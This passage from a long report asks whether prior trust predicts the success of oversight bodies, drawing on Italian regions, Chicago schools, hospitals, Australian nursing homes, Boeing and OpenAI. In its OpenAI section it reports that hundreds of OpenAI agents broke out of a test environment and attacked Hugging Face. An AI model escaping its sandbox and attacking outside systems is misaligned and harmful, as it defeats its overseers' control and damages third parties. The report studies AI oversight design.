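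Solt found no significant evidence that clubs and newspapers helped indirectly by getting people into politics, either in the country as a whole or in either half. Participation outside patronage depended instead on economic development and on who had owned the land. He measured land ownership by the share of farmland in 1930 that belonged to farms of between 10 and 100 hectares, which a family could live on. This share was 59% in Emilia-Romagna and 16% in Abruzzi. Families with farms of this size could vote as they liked because they didn't need a patron to get by, as peasants on tiny plots did. Solt argues that the political organisations and patronage networks of the early postwar years outlasted the farms.

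Economic development, which was part of the explanation in the 1983 article but not in the book, therefore returned as a cause of participation. Solt also found that early development predicted later participation, while early participation did not predict later development. He concluded that any causal effect almost certainly runs from development to participation. This test used only sixteen observations, which is little evidence for such a confident conclusion.

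### Associating and holding officials to account

According to Solt's reanalysis of the Italian case, government improves when citizens can judge officials without depending on them for favours. The original explanation was that people learn to cooperate by singing or playing football together, and that this leads to good government. If Solt is right, a region full of clubs could still have bad government when its voters need the mayor's help to get a job.

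The two accounts overlap. People who vote in a referendum on nuclear power gain almost nothing personally, so referendum turnout partly measures public spirit, as Putnam and colleagues intended. Solt kept this half of their index and found that it had most of the predictive power, which narrows the claim about prior norms more than it refutes it.

This difference affects what someone should look for before creating an institution. If associating were enough, they could look for friendly relations and a busy social life. If accountability matters more, they should ask who can find out what the people in charge have done, and whether those in charge can punish anyone who complains. In a company, they would look for staff who can challenge a manager without risking their next promotion.

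### Later tests in the United States, Italy and China

*Social capital and the quality of Government* (Knack, 2000) examined the same question in American states, measuring social capital by trust, volunteering and census response. States with more social capital got better ratings from the Government Performance Project, which assessed state governments. The relationship held after Knack added various controls, allowed for unusual states, and corrected for the possibility that good government produces social capital.

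Knack's study makes it less likely that the pattern is an accident of Italian history. But the states had existed for generations, so the study does not test what happens when an institution is new. His index also combines trust with volunteering, so it is poorly suited to separating the two accounts. In *The Effects of Social Capital on Government Performance and Turnover*, Lockwood, Porcelli and colleagues (2021) object that the ratings rest on 35 criteria, some of which have nothing to do with spending or services.

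Lockwood and colleagues studied Italy again with far more cases, using official data on over 6,600 municipalities to measure how efficiently each one turned money into services. Because good government might itself create trust, they also used a survey showing that people's social norms depend strongly on where their families came from, especially their mothers and maternal grandmothers. A town's present government can hardly have influenced life in the provinces those relatives came from, so the part of the town's social capital that reflects family origins is less likely to result from that government. It could still reflect other things that families brought with them, such as education or money.

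Mayors generally performed better in municipalities with more social capital. The effect was stronger in their first term than in their second, when the law barred them from running again. This suggests that social capital works partly by making politicians worry about re-election, which fits Solt's account.

Mayors in those municipalities were also less likely to keep their jobs. Lockwood and colleagues built a model in which trust, defined as the belief that politicians care about voters' welfare, usually makes voters more likely to dismiss bad politicians. Voters have more reason to replace a bad politician if they expect most others to be decent than if they think all politicians are crooks.

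Lockwood and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier study of Italian members of parliament found the opposite effect on turnover. Voters with more social capital may also be more selective about whom they re-elect. *Local government fiscal policy, social capital and electoral payoff* found that, across 6,000 Italian municipalities from 2003 to 2012, social capital improved the re-election odds of mayors who favoured investment over day-to-day spending.

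The closest evidence on whether prior norms help a new institution comes from rural China. *Making Democracy Work* (Martinez-Bravo, Padró i Miquel and colleagues, 2017), a paper that shares its title with Putnam's book, studied the introduction of village elections. It recorded which villages had voluntary and social organisations, the most important being the temple, a centre of village social life. After elections began, public goods increased much more in villages with temples than in those without.

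Villages began holding elections in different years. An early version of *Making Democracy Work* explains that the researchers could therefore compare the change within a village when elections began with the change over the same period in villages that didn't have them yet. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between villages, including the kind of regional gap that inflated the Italian correlations. Temple villages could still have had some other advantage that became useful only with elections, although the researchers tested alternative explanations and ruled them out.

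This result gives more support than Solt's to the idea that associations improve government. Temples were associated with better government once villagers also had elections through which to use their connections. Perhaps football clubs had little effect on government in Italy because the regions that had them already had elections and other ways of organising politically, but nobody has tested this.

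### What the reform did for the less civic regions

Civic habits predicted how well a region did compared with others, but Putnam and colleagues found that the reform also benefited the south, where those habits were weaker. In both halves of the country, regional politicians became more moderate and pragmatic, and most voters and community leaders thought the new governments were better than what came before. After twenty years, however, the southern regions were no better off relative to the north than they had been in 1970.

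A regional government's performance probably depended on who was governing as well as where. After 1975 the Communist Party joined governing coalitions in several regions with weak civic traditions, and performance there tended to improve. The civic index could not fully explain the party's better record. This evidence is less gloomy than the view of the reforming president of one of the less civic regions, who called the book's findings "a counsel of despair" because they implied that nothing he did would make a difference.

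## Whether trust predicted the success of reforms in schools, hospitals and nursing homes

Research in Chicago schools, hospitals in three countries and Australian nursing homes looked inside organisations, unlike the Italian studies. The researchers studied what happened when many organisations had the same reform or the same inspectors at once, and some asked the people there about trust.

The studies did not all measure trust in the same relationship. A teacher's trust in her principal differs from an inspector's trust in the manager he is inspecting, which could be a sign of capture.

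### Chicago's schools after the 1988 reform

For *Trust in Schools* (2002), the sociologists Bryk and Schneider spent three years observing and interviewing people in twelve Chicago elementary schools. They combined this with surveys and test results from more than 400 schools. According to Education Week's *'Trusting' School Community Linked to Student Gains* (2002), they had not planned to study trust, but school staff kept bringing it up.

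The schools all went through the same reform. The book's first chapter, *The Social Foundations of Schooling*, explains that a 1988 Illinois law moved money and authority from the central office to each school. Local voters elected a council for each elementary school, made up of six parents, two other residents, two teachers and the principal. The council could hire and fire the principal, and the principal could hire new teachers without regard to seniority. Hundreds of schools therefore got a new oversight body with the same legal powers at the same time, but some then improved a lot while others hardly changed.

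Bryk and Schneider's trust score came from about two dozen survey questions about teachers' attitudes to their colleagues, their principal and parents, so it doesn't measure whether parents trusted the teachers. They judged improvement by how much pupils learned each year and whether that amount was growing, so a school with low marks could still count as improving.

The two sociologists' own summary, *Trust in Schools* (ASCD, 2003), reports the result that made the study famous. Half of the schools with high trust scores at the end of the study had improved, compared with one in seven of those with low scores. The odds of improvement were therefore six times as high in the high-trust schools (1 to 1, against 1 to 6). The improving schools raised pupils' yearly learning by 8% in reading and 20% in mathematics over five years, while the others lost ground in reading and stayed about level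 in mathematics.

### Which came first in Chicago

The schools' success could have raised their trust scores, because teachers answered the survey behind these figures in 1997 and the test results ran only to 1996. A teacher whose school has improved for several years has good reason to think that her colleagues are competent and her principal keeps his word, and both beliefs are part of relational trust.

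An invented example shows that this could produce the whole result. Suppose that 100 of 400 schools improve for reasons unrelated to trust. Afterwards, teachers report high trust in 100 schools, 50 of which improved, and low trust in another 100, 14 of which improved. Half of the high-trust schools have then improved, compared with about one in seven of the low-trust schools, even though trust caused none of the improvement.

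Bryk and Schneider also had a survey from 1994. Education Week reported that schools with strong trust that year were three times as likely to improve as schools with weak trust. A strong link between trust and achievement remained after Bryk and Schneider controlled for poverty, racial isolation and how often pupils moved. This is better evidence, but the 1994 survey came partway through the improvement. *The Essential Supports for School Improvement* (Sebring, Allensworth and colleagues, 2006) reports that in the quarter of schools whose reading scores rose most, the gains came between 1993 and 1996. Some teachers may already have seen their schools improving by spring 1994.

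Bryk and Schneider thought their most significant finding was that schools with weak trust in both 1994 and 1997 had virtually no chance of improving in either subject. Nearly all the schools that improved despite low trust in 1997 must therefore have had better trust in 1994. This fits the idea that a school needs some trust to start a reform, even if that trust later declines.

But we still can't tell from two low trust scores whether distrust or failure came first, because repeated failure also gives teachers a lasting reason to distrust each other. The finding makes it less likely that the low scores were a passing mood, and it is a useful warning sign. If staff at an organisation have reported distrust for years, anyone proposing an optimistic plan for its new oversight body needs to explain what will be different.

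The trust score may also partly measure competence, because teachers usually know whether their colleagues can teach. A school with good teachers should get a high trust score and good test results even if trust has no effect. Controlling for poverty does not remove this problem.

### How two schools gained and lost trust

The case studies follow events in order, so they help with questions the surveys can't settle. At a school that Bryk and Schneider call Holiday, parents and teachers praised the principal for his openness and his willingness to reach out to them. Few people would have predicted much trust there, because the principal was a white man and all the pupils were African American children from low-income families. He also used his new legal power to choose teachers, which ASCD describes as a key part of building trust at the school.

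At a school given the pseudonym Ridgeway, people thought the principal was caring but were unsure what his views were. When people complained about weak teachers, he visited their classrooms and demonstrated lessons. The teachers did not improve, and he took no further action. Parents could not understand why the staff put up with this. Parent leaders demanded a programme to make adults treat pupils with respect, but were rude to the staff while doing so. Eventually, even the arrangements for a kindergarten graduation caused a long dispute.

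These cases are evidence against a simple version of the claim about prior norms. Some of the trust at Holiday came after the reform and partly because of it, since the law let the principal build a staff people could rely on. Ridgeway's principal was kind but lost people's trust by failing to act. His equivalent on an AI company's internal safety board would be a well-liked chair who never follows up on a bad test result.

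The two schools show that powers and trust can grow together, which a founder who treats trust as a fixed precondition would miss. Because the schools were chosen to illustrate a contrast, they can't show how often either pattern occurs.

### Later Chicago studies that measured conditions first

Sebring and colleagues followed the same reform but scored schools on a longer list of conditions: leadership, ties with parents, teachers' commitment and openness to new ideas, safety, and how well the curriculum fitted together. Of the schools with strong leadership in 1994, 42% improved substantially in mathematics, compared with 6% of those with weak leadership. The researchers acknowledged that, strictly speaking, they could not claim the strengths had caused the improvement.

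They also considered whether staff form an overall view of their school as good or bad and answer every question to match. They thought this implausible, because the questions covered several groups of people and many asked how often particular things happened. But questions about trust are more prone to this problem than questions about how often parents collect report cards.

Their later work came closer to measuring a school's strengths before its results improved. Between 1997 and 2005 they surveyed schools every two years and tested whether strength at one survey predicted better results at the next. They report this for programme coherence, which is teachers' view of whether the school coordinates its programmes and keeps them going to a good standard. Schools one standard deviation above average on coherence improved their results by 0.15 standard deviations over the following two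 years. Schools where coherence rose strongly gained another 0.10.

That effect is modest, and coherence is not the same as trust, since a strict principal could impose a well-coordinated curriculum. The Chicago research supports the broader idea that conditions inside an organisation predict how well it will do later, but this test doesn't show whether trust is one of those conditions.

Leadership may explain part of the link, since a good principal might produce both the trust and the test results. Schools with strong principals in 1991 had gained 0.5 standard deviations in teachers' commitment and openness to new ideas by 1994, and 0.4 in parents' involvement. In *Organizing Schools for Improvement* (2010), Bryk gives trust a supporting role, saying it helps schools strengthen their teaching staff and ties with parents. He adds that principals must also be prepared to use their authority,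 though they may rarely need to once new habits are established.

A school's neighbourhood also mattered. Schools with only average strengths could improve where social capital was high, but schools where it was low needed exceptional strengths to improve. Schools that strong did exist in those neighbourhoods and did improve, but they were rare.

### Infections in intensive care

Hospitals offer better outcome measures than schools, because staff can count infections and deaths. In 2004 intensive care units across Michigan began a programme to prevent bloodstream infections from tubes that doctors insert into large veins. Staff had to wash their hands, cover the patient fully, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible, and remove tubes the patient no longer needed. They also had to stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. In many hospitals that meant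 a nurse interrupting a doctor, so the programme relied on staff speaking up.

*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) reported results from 103 intensive care units. The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per thousand catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, where a catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months.

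The relevant relationships were between nurses and doctors, and between the units and the doctors who ran the programme. But the infection study did not compare high-trust units with low-trust ones. The units had also volunteered, and there was no control group. Infections of this kind were falling across the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that intensive care units had 58% fewer of them in 2009 than in 2001. Programmes like Michigan's probably account for some of that fall, but nobody can credit all of Michigan's improvement to its programme, let alone to its working relationships.

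A national agency in England then ran a programme to try to repeat the result. More than 200 units joined in stages, so that researchers could see whether infections fell faster once a unit was trained (Bion and colleagues, 2013, *'Matching Michigan'*). In adult units the infection rate fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per thousand catheter-days, but it did not fall faster after the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider improvement already under way.

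Mary Dixon-Woods, a British health care researcher, led a team that observed and interviewed staff in 19 intensive care units to find out how they had received the programme. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013) reports that many saw it as one more government scheme imposed from above. English hospitals had already had national infection campaigns with targets and penalties, and some staff suspected that the authorities would use the new data to judge them. Others thought they had already dealt with the problem. The programme made a real difference in a minority of units, where senior doctors and nurses took it up together.

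Infections fell sharply in English units even though many of their staff distrusted the programme, because other pressures were already pushing infections down. Distrust may well explain why the programme added so little, but so may England's starting rate, which was about half of Michigan's and left the programme less to do. The infection figures therefore don't show that the programme did better in Michigan than in England because Michigan's hospitals trusted it more.

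Dixon-Woods and colleagues also found in an earlier paper, *What Counts?* (2012), that units collected and interpreted infection data differently, mostly without any intention to cheat. A unit that takes more blood samples will find more infections. As with reported drug errors, this makes comparisons between units risky even when everyone is honest.

### The surgical checklist in Ontario and South Carolina

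A surgical checklist prompts the team to stop before and after an operation to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and the sponge count. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced one. Governments and hospital groups then tried to spread the checklist more widely, and the two best-known attempts had different results.

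| | Ontario | South Carolina, hospitals that finished the programme | South Carolina, other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the checklist arrived | The province required hospitals to report publicly on its use | Hospitals volunteered | No completed programme |
| Number of hospitals | 101 | 14 | 44 |
| Deaths within 30 days, before | 0.71% | 3.38% | 3.50% |
| Deaths within 30 days, after | 0.65% | 2.84% | 3.71% |

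The Ontario figures come from *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach and colleagues, 2014), which compared over 100,000 operations in the three months before each hospital adopted the checklist with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths fell slightly and complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly every operation. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued in an accompanying editorial that the likely reason for the lack of significant improvement was that staff had not really used it. If he was right, Ontario had symbolic compliance on a large scale, with staff ticking the boxes without doing the checks.

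The South Carolina figures come from *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (Haynes and colleagues, 2017). The hospitals that finished the programme started with about the same death rate as the others. Their rate then fell by 0.54 percentage points while the others' rose by 0.21, a gap of 0.75 points. A general improvement in surgery can't explain the gap, because both groups were in the same state over the same years.

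This still doesn't show that trust made the difference. The state invited all its hospitals, and the fourteen that finished had managers who cared enough about surgical safety to spend years on it. These hospitals may have been making other improvements at the same time. Their staff may also have trusted each other more at the start, but finishing a voluntary programme is a poor measure of that, because a badly run hospital with one determined chief surgeon might have finished too.

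The two cases also don't cleanly compare voluntary adoption with compulsion. The death rates show that the researchers counted different mixes of operations. Ontario's windows were only three months long, whereas South Carolina's hospitals had from 2010 to 2013 to practise and adapt the checklist. Ontario's surgeons might have done as well with three years and some coaching.

To find out whether prior trust or time and training explained the gains, researchers would have to survey trust in a large group of hospitals, then randomly choose which ones must adopt the checklist. If high-trust hospitals gained more from adopting it, prior trust would explain the difference. If high-trust and low-trust hospitals gained equally once they had time and training, the founder of an oversight body should focus on providing those. None of the four hospital programmes was set up this way, so their results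 can't show which explanation is right.

### Australian nursing homes and their inspectors

The nursing-home studies come closest to the relationship between an external regulator and a developer, because they are about inspectors and the people they inspect. In 1987 the Australian government took over nursing-home inspection from the states and set 31 new standards for things such as health care, privacy and safety. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) reports that at least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, visited each home for an average of six and a half hours. They then discussed their ratings with the staff and agreed on plans to fix what was wrong.

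Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite used these ratings to give each home a compliance score from 0 to 31. Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341, mostly 18 to 20 months later. Makkai and Braithwaite could then measure whether a home had improved, given its first score, which is a better design than comparing good homes with bad ones at a single moment.

In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) asked whether inspectors' trust in managers produces goodwill that improves compliance, or whether managers take advantage of it. Compliance improved more where managers believed that the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy.

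However, inspectors behaved more distrustfully, and intervened more, in homes that they had reason to think were slipping into poor care. A manager who felt trusted may therefore have been running a home that was going to improve anyway. Inspectors' good judgement would then produce the same correlation even if their trust had no effect.

In their 1996 paper, Makkai and Braithwaite measured six aspects of fairness, including consistency, lack of bias and respect for rights. Only one, the manager's sense of having had some control over the process, was significantly associated with improvement. A manager might have felt this because the inspectors had listened to her, for example. For an AI regulator, that would mean hearing the developer's case before settling a finding.

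This study has a smaller version of the Chicago problem. Makkai and Braithwaite asked managers about control after the second inspection, so a manager whose home had just scored well may have remembered the inspectors as good listeners. They could also question only managers who were still in their jobs. By the second inspection, 103 of the 341 homes had changed their manager, and some of those who left may have had the worst relations with inspectors.

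### Trust, firmness and capture

Inspectors in these studies could trust a manager and still be strict. Nursing homes improved significantly after visits from teams that believed in clearly disapproving of bad care while treating managers with respect. Compliance dropped in homes visited by teams that treated managers as bad people. Results for homes visited by tolerant, understanding teams fell between the two. So an inspector who overlooks problems to keep a relationship friendly seems to get less improvement than one who points them out politely.

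Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 managers for *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (1991). They found partial support for the idea that managers complied more when they thought inspectors would detect violations, but no support for the idea that they complied more when they thought punishment was likely or severe. Few penalties were available, and one was a fine of only $2,000, so the finding on punishment is weak evidence of how managers would respond to a regulator that can fine a company a percentage of its worldwide turnover. The study does suggest that trust works alongside inspection and can't replace it.

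Unfair punishment can also backfire. The head of an American nursing-home trade association told the researchers that an administrator who resented a fine would take the money from residents' food and blame the government. A lobbyist has an interest in opposing fines, but an AI company could similarly pay a fine out of its safety team's budget.

Makkai and Braithwaite's work on capture explains why friendliness is hard to interpret. In their 1992 article *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, they found three separate forms among Australian inspectors:

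- identifying with the industry;
- sympathising with the particular problems that homes had in meeting the standards;
- not being tough about enforcement.

Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. An inspector's past job did not predict the other two forms of capture, but hoping for a future job in the industry did. A regulator that refuses to hire developers' former staff would therefore miss much of the problem if its own staff all hope to work for a developer next.

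The trust finding could also reflect capture, because the compliance scores came from inspectors. A sympathetic inspector could both make a manager feel trusted and rate her home generously. When independent inspectors rated 50 homes again, their scores correlated with the originals at 0.93 to 0.96. Individual favouritism is therefore an unlikely explanation, but this check would not reveal leniency that all the inspectors shared.

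### How far the comparison with AI oversight reaches

These organisations all differ from a frontier AI developer in ways that affect what trust can achieve. Chicago's teachers and parents argued about methods, but both wanted the children to learn. At an AI company, an oversight body's ruling may block a product launch the staff have worked on for a year, and possibly reduce the value of their shares. People can trust each other completely and still disagree about whether to accept those losses. The school findings are therefore more relevant to whether an engineer will show the safety team an awkward result than to whether her company will obey a ruling to delay a launch.

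Feedback is also slower for an AI oversight body. When an intensive care unit adopts a new routine, staff can see within months whether fewer patients are getting infections, and a drop gives sceptical doctors a reason to cooperate. An AI oversight body that prevents a rare disaster has no comparable result to show sceptics. It would need smaller, more frequent results, such as faults that it found and the developer fixed before release.

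The nursing homes are the closest match to AI oversight, since they involve outside inspectors, written standards and repeated visits. But inspectors could see most of what mattered by walking round the building, and their 31 standards produced consistent ratings. An AI regulator may have to ask the developer's own engineers what to look at and how to interpret it. A cooperative relationship is therefore more valuable to an AI regulator, which would learn less without one, but also more dangerous, because the regulator is less able to notice when the cooperation is misleading. In Australia, a second team could check the first team's work by visiting the same home. Doing this for a frontier model would require a second group of experts with the same access who don't rely on the first group's contacts at the company.

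## Assessing trust and cooperation inside an AI developer

The findings about Italian regions, Chicago schools and nursing homes help the founder of an AI oversight body only if they also apply to AI companies. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. Prior norms predicted which new institutions worked well elsewhere.
2. The norms were part of the cause of that success.
3. The same mechanism operates inside an AI company.
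4. Someone can measure a company's norms before its oversight body starts work.

Not everyone needs all four premises. A minister who wants to know whether a developer's new safety board will work can do without the causal premise, because a symptom can predict success as well as a cause can. A founder who plans to build trust so that her board will work does need it, because if trust is only a symptom of good management, she could increase trust without improving the management or the board.

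There is fairly good evidence that some norms predict outcomes, but only some. In Italy the norm was voting free of patronage, and in Australian nursing homes it was managers' sense of control over the inspection, neither of which is about people being friendly.

The causal premise has weaker support. The Chinese village elections are the best evidence for it, while the Chicago and hospital studies could not separate trust from other causes. A cautious reader might conclude that norms probably contribute, but by an unknown amount.

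### Why a trusting company may resist its overseer

In Putnam and colleagues' theory, trust helps people act together for a shared gain. But an oversight body sometimes has to impose a loss on the people it depends on, for example by delaying a product when the delay mostly benefits people outside the company. Trust still helps the staff cooperate in that case, but they may do so against the overseer.

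Suppose a developer's staff have little trust in each other. They notice a hazard with probability 0.6 and report it to the oversight body with probability 0.6. The overseers understand the report with probability 0.8 and rule correctly with probability 0.9, and the company obeys with probability 0.8. About 21% of hazards get corrected. Now suppose the staff become close. They share puzzling results, so noticing rises to 0.9, but they are more reluctant to report a friend's project, so reporting falls to 0.5. They also resist unwelcome rulings together, so obedience falls to 0.5. The share of hazards corrected drops to about 16%, even though staff trust each other more and notice more hazards.

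These numbers are invented, and different ones would give the opposite result. But they show why the founder can't use a single score for "trust" to predict whether oversight will work, and has to ask who trusts whom.

| Who trusts whom | Steps of the oversight chain it helps | Steps it can harm |
|---|---|---|
| Staff trust their colleagues | Noticing, because people show each other odd results early; reporting within the team | Reporting to outsiders, when it would get a friend into trouble; obeying, when the team rallies against a ruling |
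| Staff trust the company's leaders | Reporting to managers, because staff expect them to act | Noticing, when staff assume that the leaders have the risk in hand; obeying a ruling that the leaders oppose |
| Staff trust outside overseers | Reporting to the overseers; understanding, because engineers explain what a result means; obeying, because the ruling seems fair | Ruling, if the friendliness becomes mutual and the overseers go easy on people they like |

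### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Later reporting suggested that directors thought he had misled them, most notably by leading one director to believe, falsely, that another wanted a third removed. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but he was back within days. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* (May 2024) reports that 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him.

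The board made a ruling and the company did not obey it, even though the staff were remarkably united and loyal. This suggests that trust inside an organisation is not enough to make oversight work. Someone who thinks oversight depends on norms that already exist could still say the case supports her view, because the staff did not trust the board itself. But she should have to say beforehand which kind of trust counts, because otherwise she could explain any result.

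The letter is also a poor measure of what the staff believed. Many employees owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving the week, and the board had told them very little about its reasons. When a letter circulates among colleagues, they can see who hasn't signed it. Some people probably signed out of loyalty, some for the money and some to avoid standing out.

Transformer lists four employees who appear not to have signed: Leopold Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. All four had left by mid-May 2024, including one who was dismissed. Their departures don't establish that OpenAI drove out the people who sided with the board. The article was about people who had left, so its list can't show whether non-signers left more often than signers. Refusing to sign also did not necessarily mean supporting the directors, since Leike had called on the board to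 resign.

A later investigation found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board in March 2024. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. Investigators who offer no confidential channel will hear mostly from people who already trust the leadership or have little to lose.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

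In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, carry out a limited inquiry and made one of its own safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, the technical contact. On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak.

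The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff then called in Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to the article, the staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside researcher METR had hired to help with its inquiry. OpenAI dismissed all three, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as 1 October.

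Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to three of OpenAI's safety and advisory groups, including its Safety and Security Committee. They deny being the source of the leak and say they stayed within the norms of their jobs at the time. Korbak's work required close contact with METR, and OpenAI was still developing its policies for the inquiry while he did that work. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He had discussed it with directors and senior executives, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had access to an executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

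Korbak also wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story. All three said the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information. In its first statement, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the company accused them of "breaking the trust essential to our work". In a second statement on 9 October, which Financial Express printed, OpenAI's research leaders said they had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said they generally keep employment matters private.

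The company told NPR that the three had broken policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It told The Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the Journal that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself.

OpenAI does have secrets to protect. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Even before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, some staff had complained that outsiders could get at the company's technology too easily. A company that responds to such complaints will have to enforce its rules on information more strictly, and some of the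 people it catches breaking them may also be its critics.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The researchers can't answer an unspecified charge, and they may not know everything the company found. Privacy is a legitimate reason for OpenAI's silence, though the silence also suits the company. An independent reviewer with access to the files could check whether a written policy already forbade what the three did, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar breaches even though they had not criticised the company.

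Part of the damage to an oversight body is the same whether the three employees lost their jobs for leaking secrets or for talking to METR. If staff can't tell which it was, the safe course is to avoid METR. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, and no published survey confirms it.

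The episode also casts doubt on the premise that someone can measure norms beforehand. The researchers themselves say that OpenAI's staff could disagree openly until that week. They mention in their letter that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for slowing AI development. In a public post that Mowshowitz quotes, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. The company might well have scored high on speaking up in an August survey, but that score could have been badly out of date by mid-October.

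### Developments after the dismissals

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to answer by 13 November what the three dismissed employees had shared, why it was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

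The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. Critics said the access fell well short of the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four, say that if an unapproved employee approaches an assessor, the assessor must bring in OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors may ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

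In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them, but he thought the company had not kept Altman's promise. The rule about unapproved employees matters most for reporting, because an engineer with an awkward fact to disclose can't first talk to the assessor privately to see how they might respond. She has also just seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over outside contacts.

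Anthropic has tried a different rule, telling staff that they should share information with METR except in certain categories, such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models), the Wall Street Journal reports. A general permission with listed exceptions leaves employees less to guess at than a list of approved people. However, the exception for architectures covers part of the dispute at OpenAI, where the three researchers were worried about architectures that hide a model's reasoning. An Anthropic employee with the same worry would need to know how much she could tell METR about the architecture behind it.

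California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced its assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. Bonta's claim about culture is so far an allegation. If the case reaches the stage where the two sides exchange documents, it could produce better evidence about how managers treated warnings than any journalist has had.

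### What an expert panel found at Boeing

Outsiders have already measured norms inside a large technical company. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet its rules. Boeing pays these employees, and their findings can delay its deliveries. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required an independent expert panel to examine the arrangement and Boeing's safety culture.

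The panel, which reported in February 2024, read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. It found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the company on safety culture. Some interviewees, including employees who did work on the regulator's behalf, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

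Boeing had reorganised the management of those employees to make interference harder, which the panel considered an improvement. But the panel found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings the company uses to decide whom to lay off first. A founder can look for the same weakness at an AI developer. For example, a charter that calls a tester independent will not help much if the head of the product being tested sets the tester's bonus.

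The panel also shows the limits of this kind of assessment. It started work years after the crashes, so its findings don't show whether a survey in 2015 would have predicted them. Some of the distrust it found may have resulted from the crashes and the layoffs that followed. The panel also had legal backing when it asked Boeing for documents and interviews, while someone planning an oversight body for an AI developer may have only the developer's permission.

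### An assessment procedure

The founder can assess a developer from four kinds of evidence: an anonymous survey, the careers of past dissenters, the terms on which people leave, and how the company handled earlier warnings. She should use all four, because a company can look good on any one of them for the wrong reasons.

Assessors should survey staff and compare the answers across ranks. Someone outside the company should run the survey and hold the answers, because staff who know that their employer has asked colleagues to unlock their phones may not believe an internal survey is anonymous. The survey should ask separately about colleagues, leaders and overseers, and ask about events where possible. "In the past six months, did you keep a safety concern to yourself?" is better than "Do you feel safe speaking up?", because the answer depends less on the employee's general mood.

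A company-wide average can hide the group differences the founder most needs to know about. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of whom test models for dangers. If 40% of the testers and 90% of everyone else say they could safely challenge a launch, the company can truthfully report 85% overall. The founder should compare managers with their staff, and safety teams with product teams. She shouldn't publish results for very small groups, because everyone in a team of five will guess who gave the one bad answer.

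She should also work out how much the employees who didn't reply could change the result, because people who are afraid may be the least likely to reply. If 60% of staff reply and 80% of those say they feel safe, the true figure for the whole company could be from 48% to 88%.

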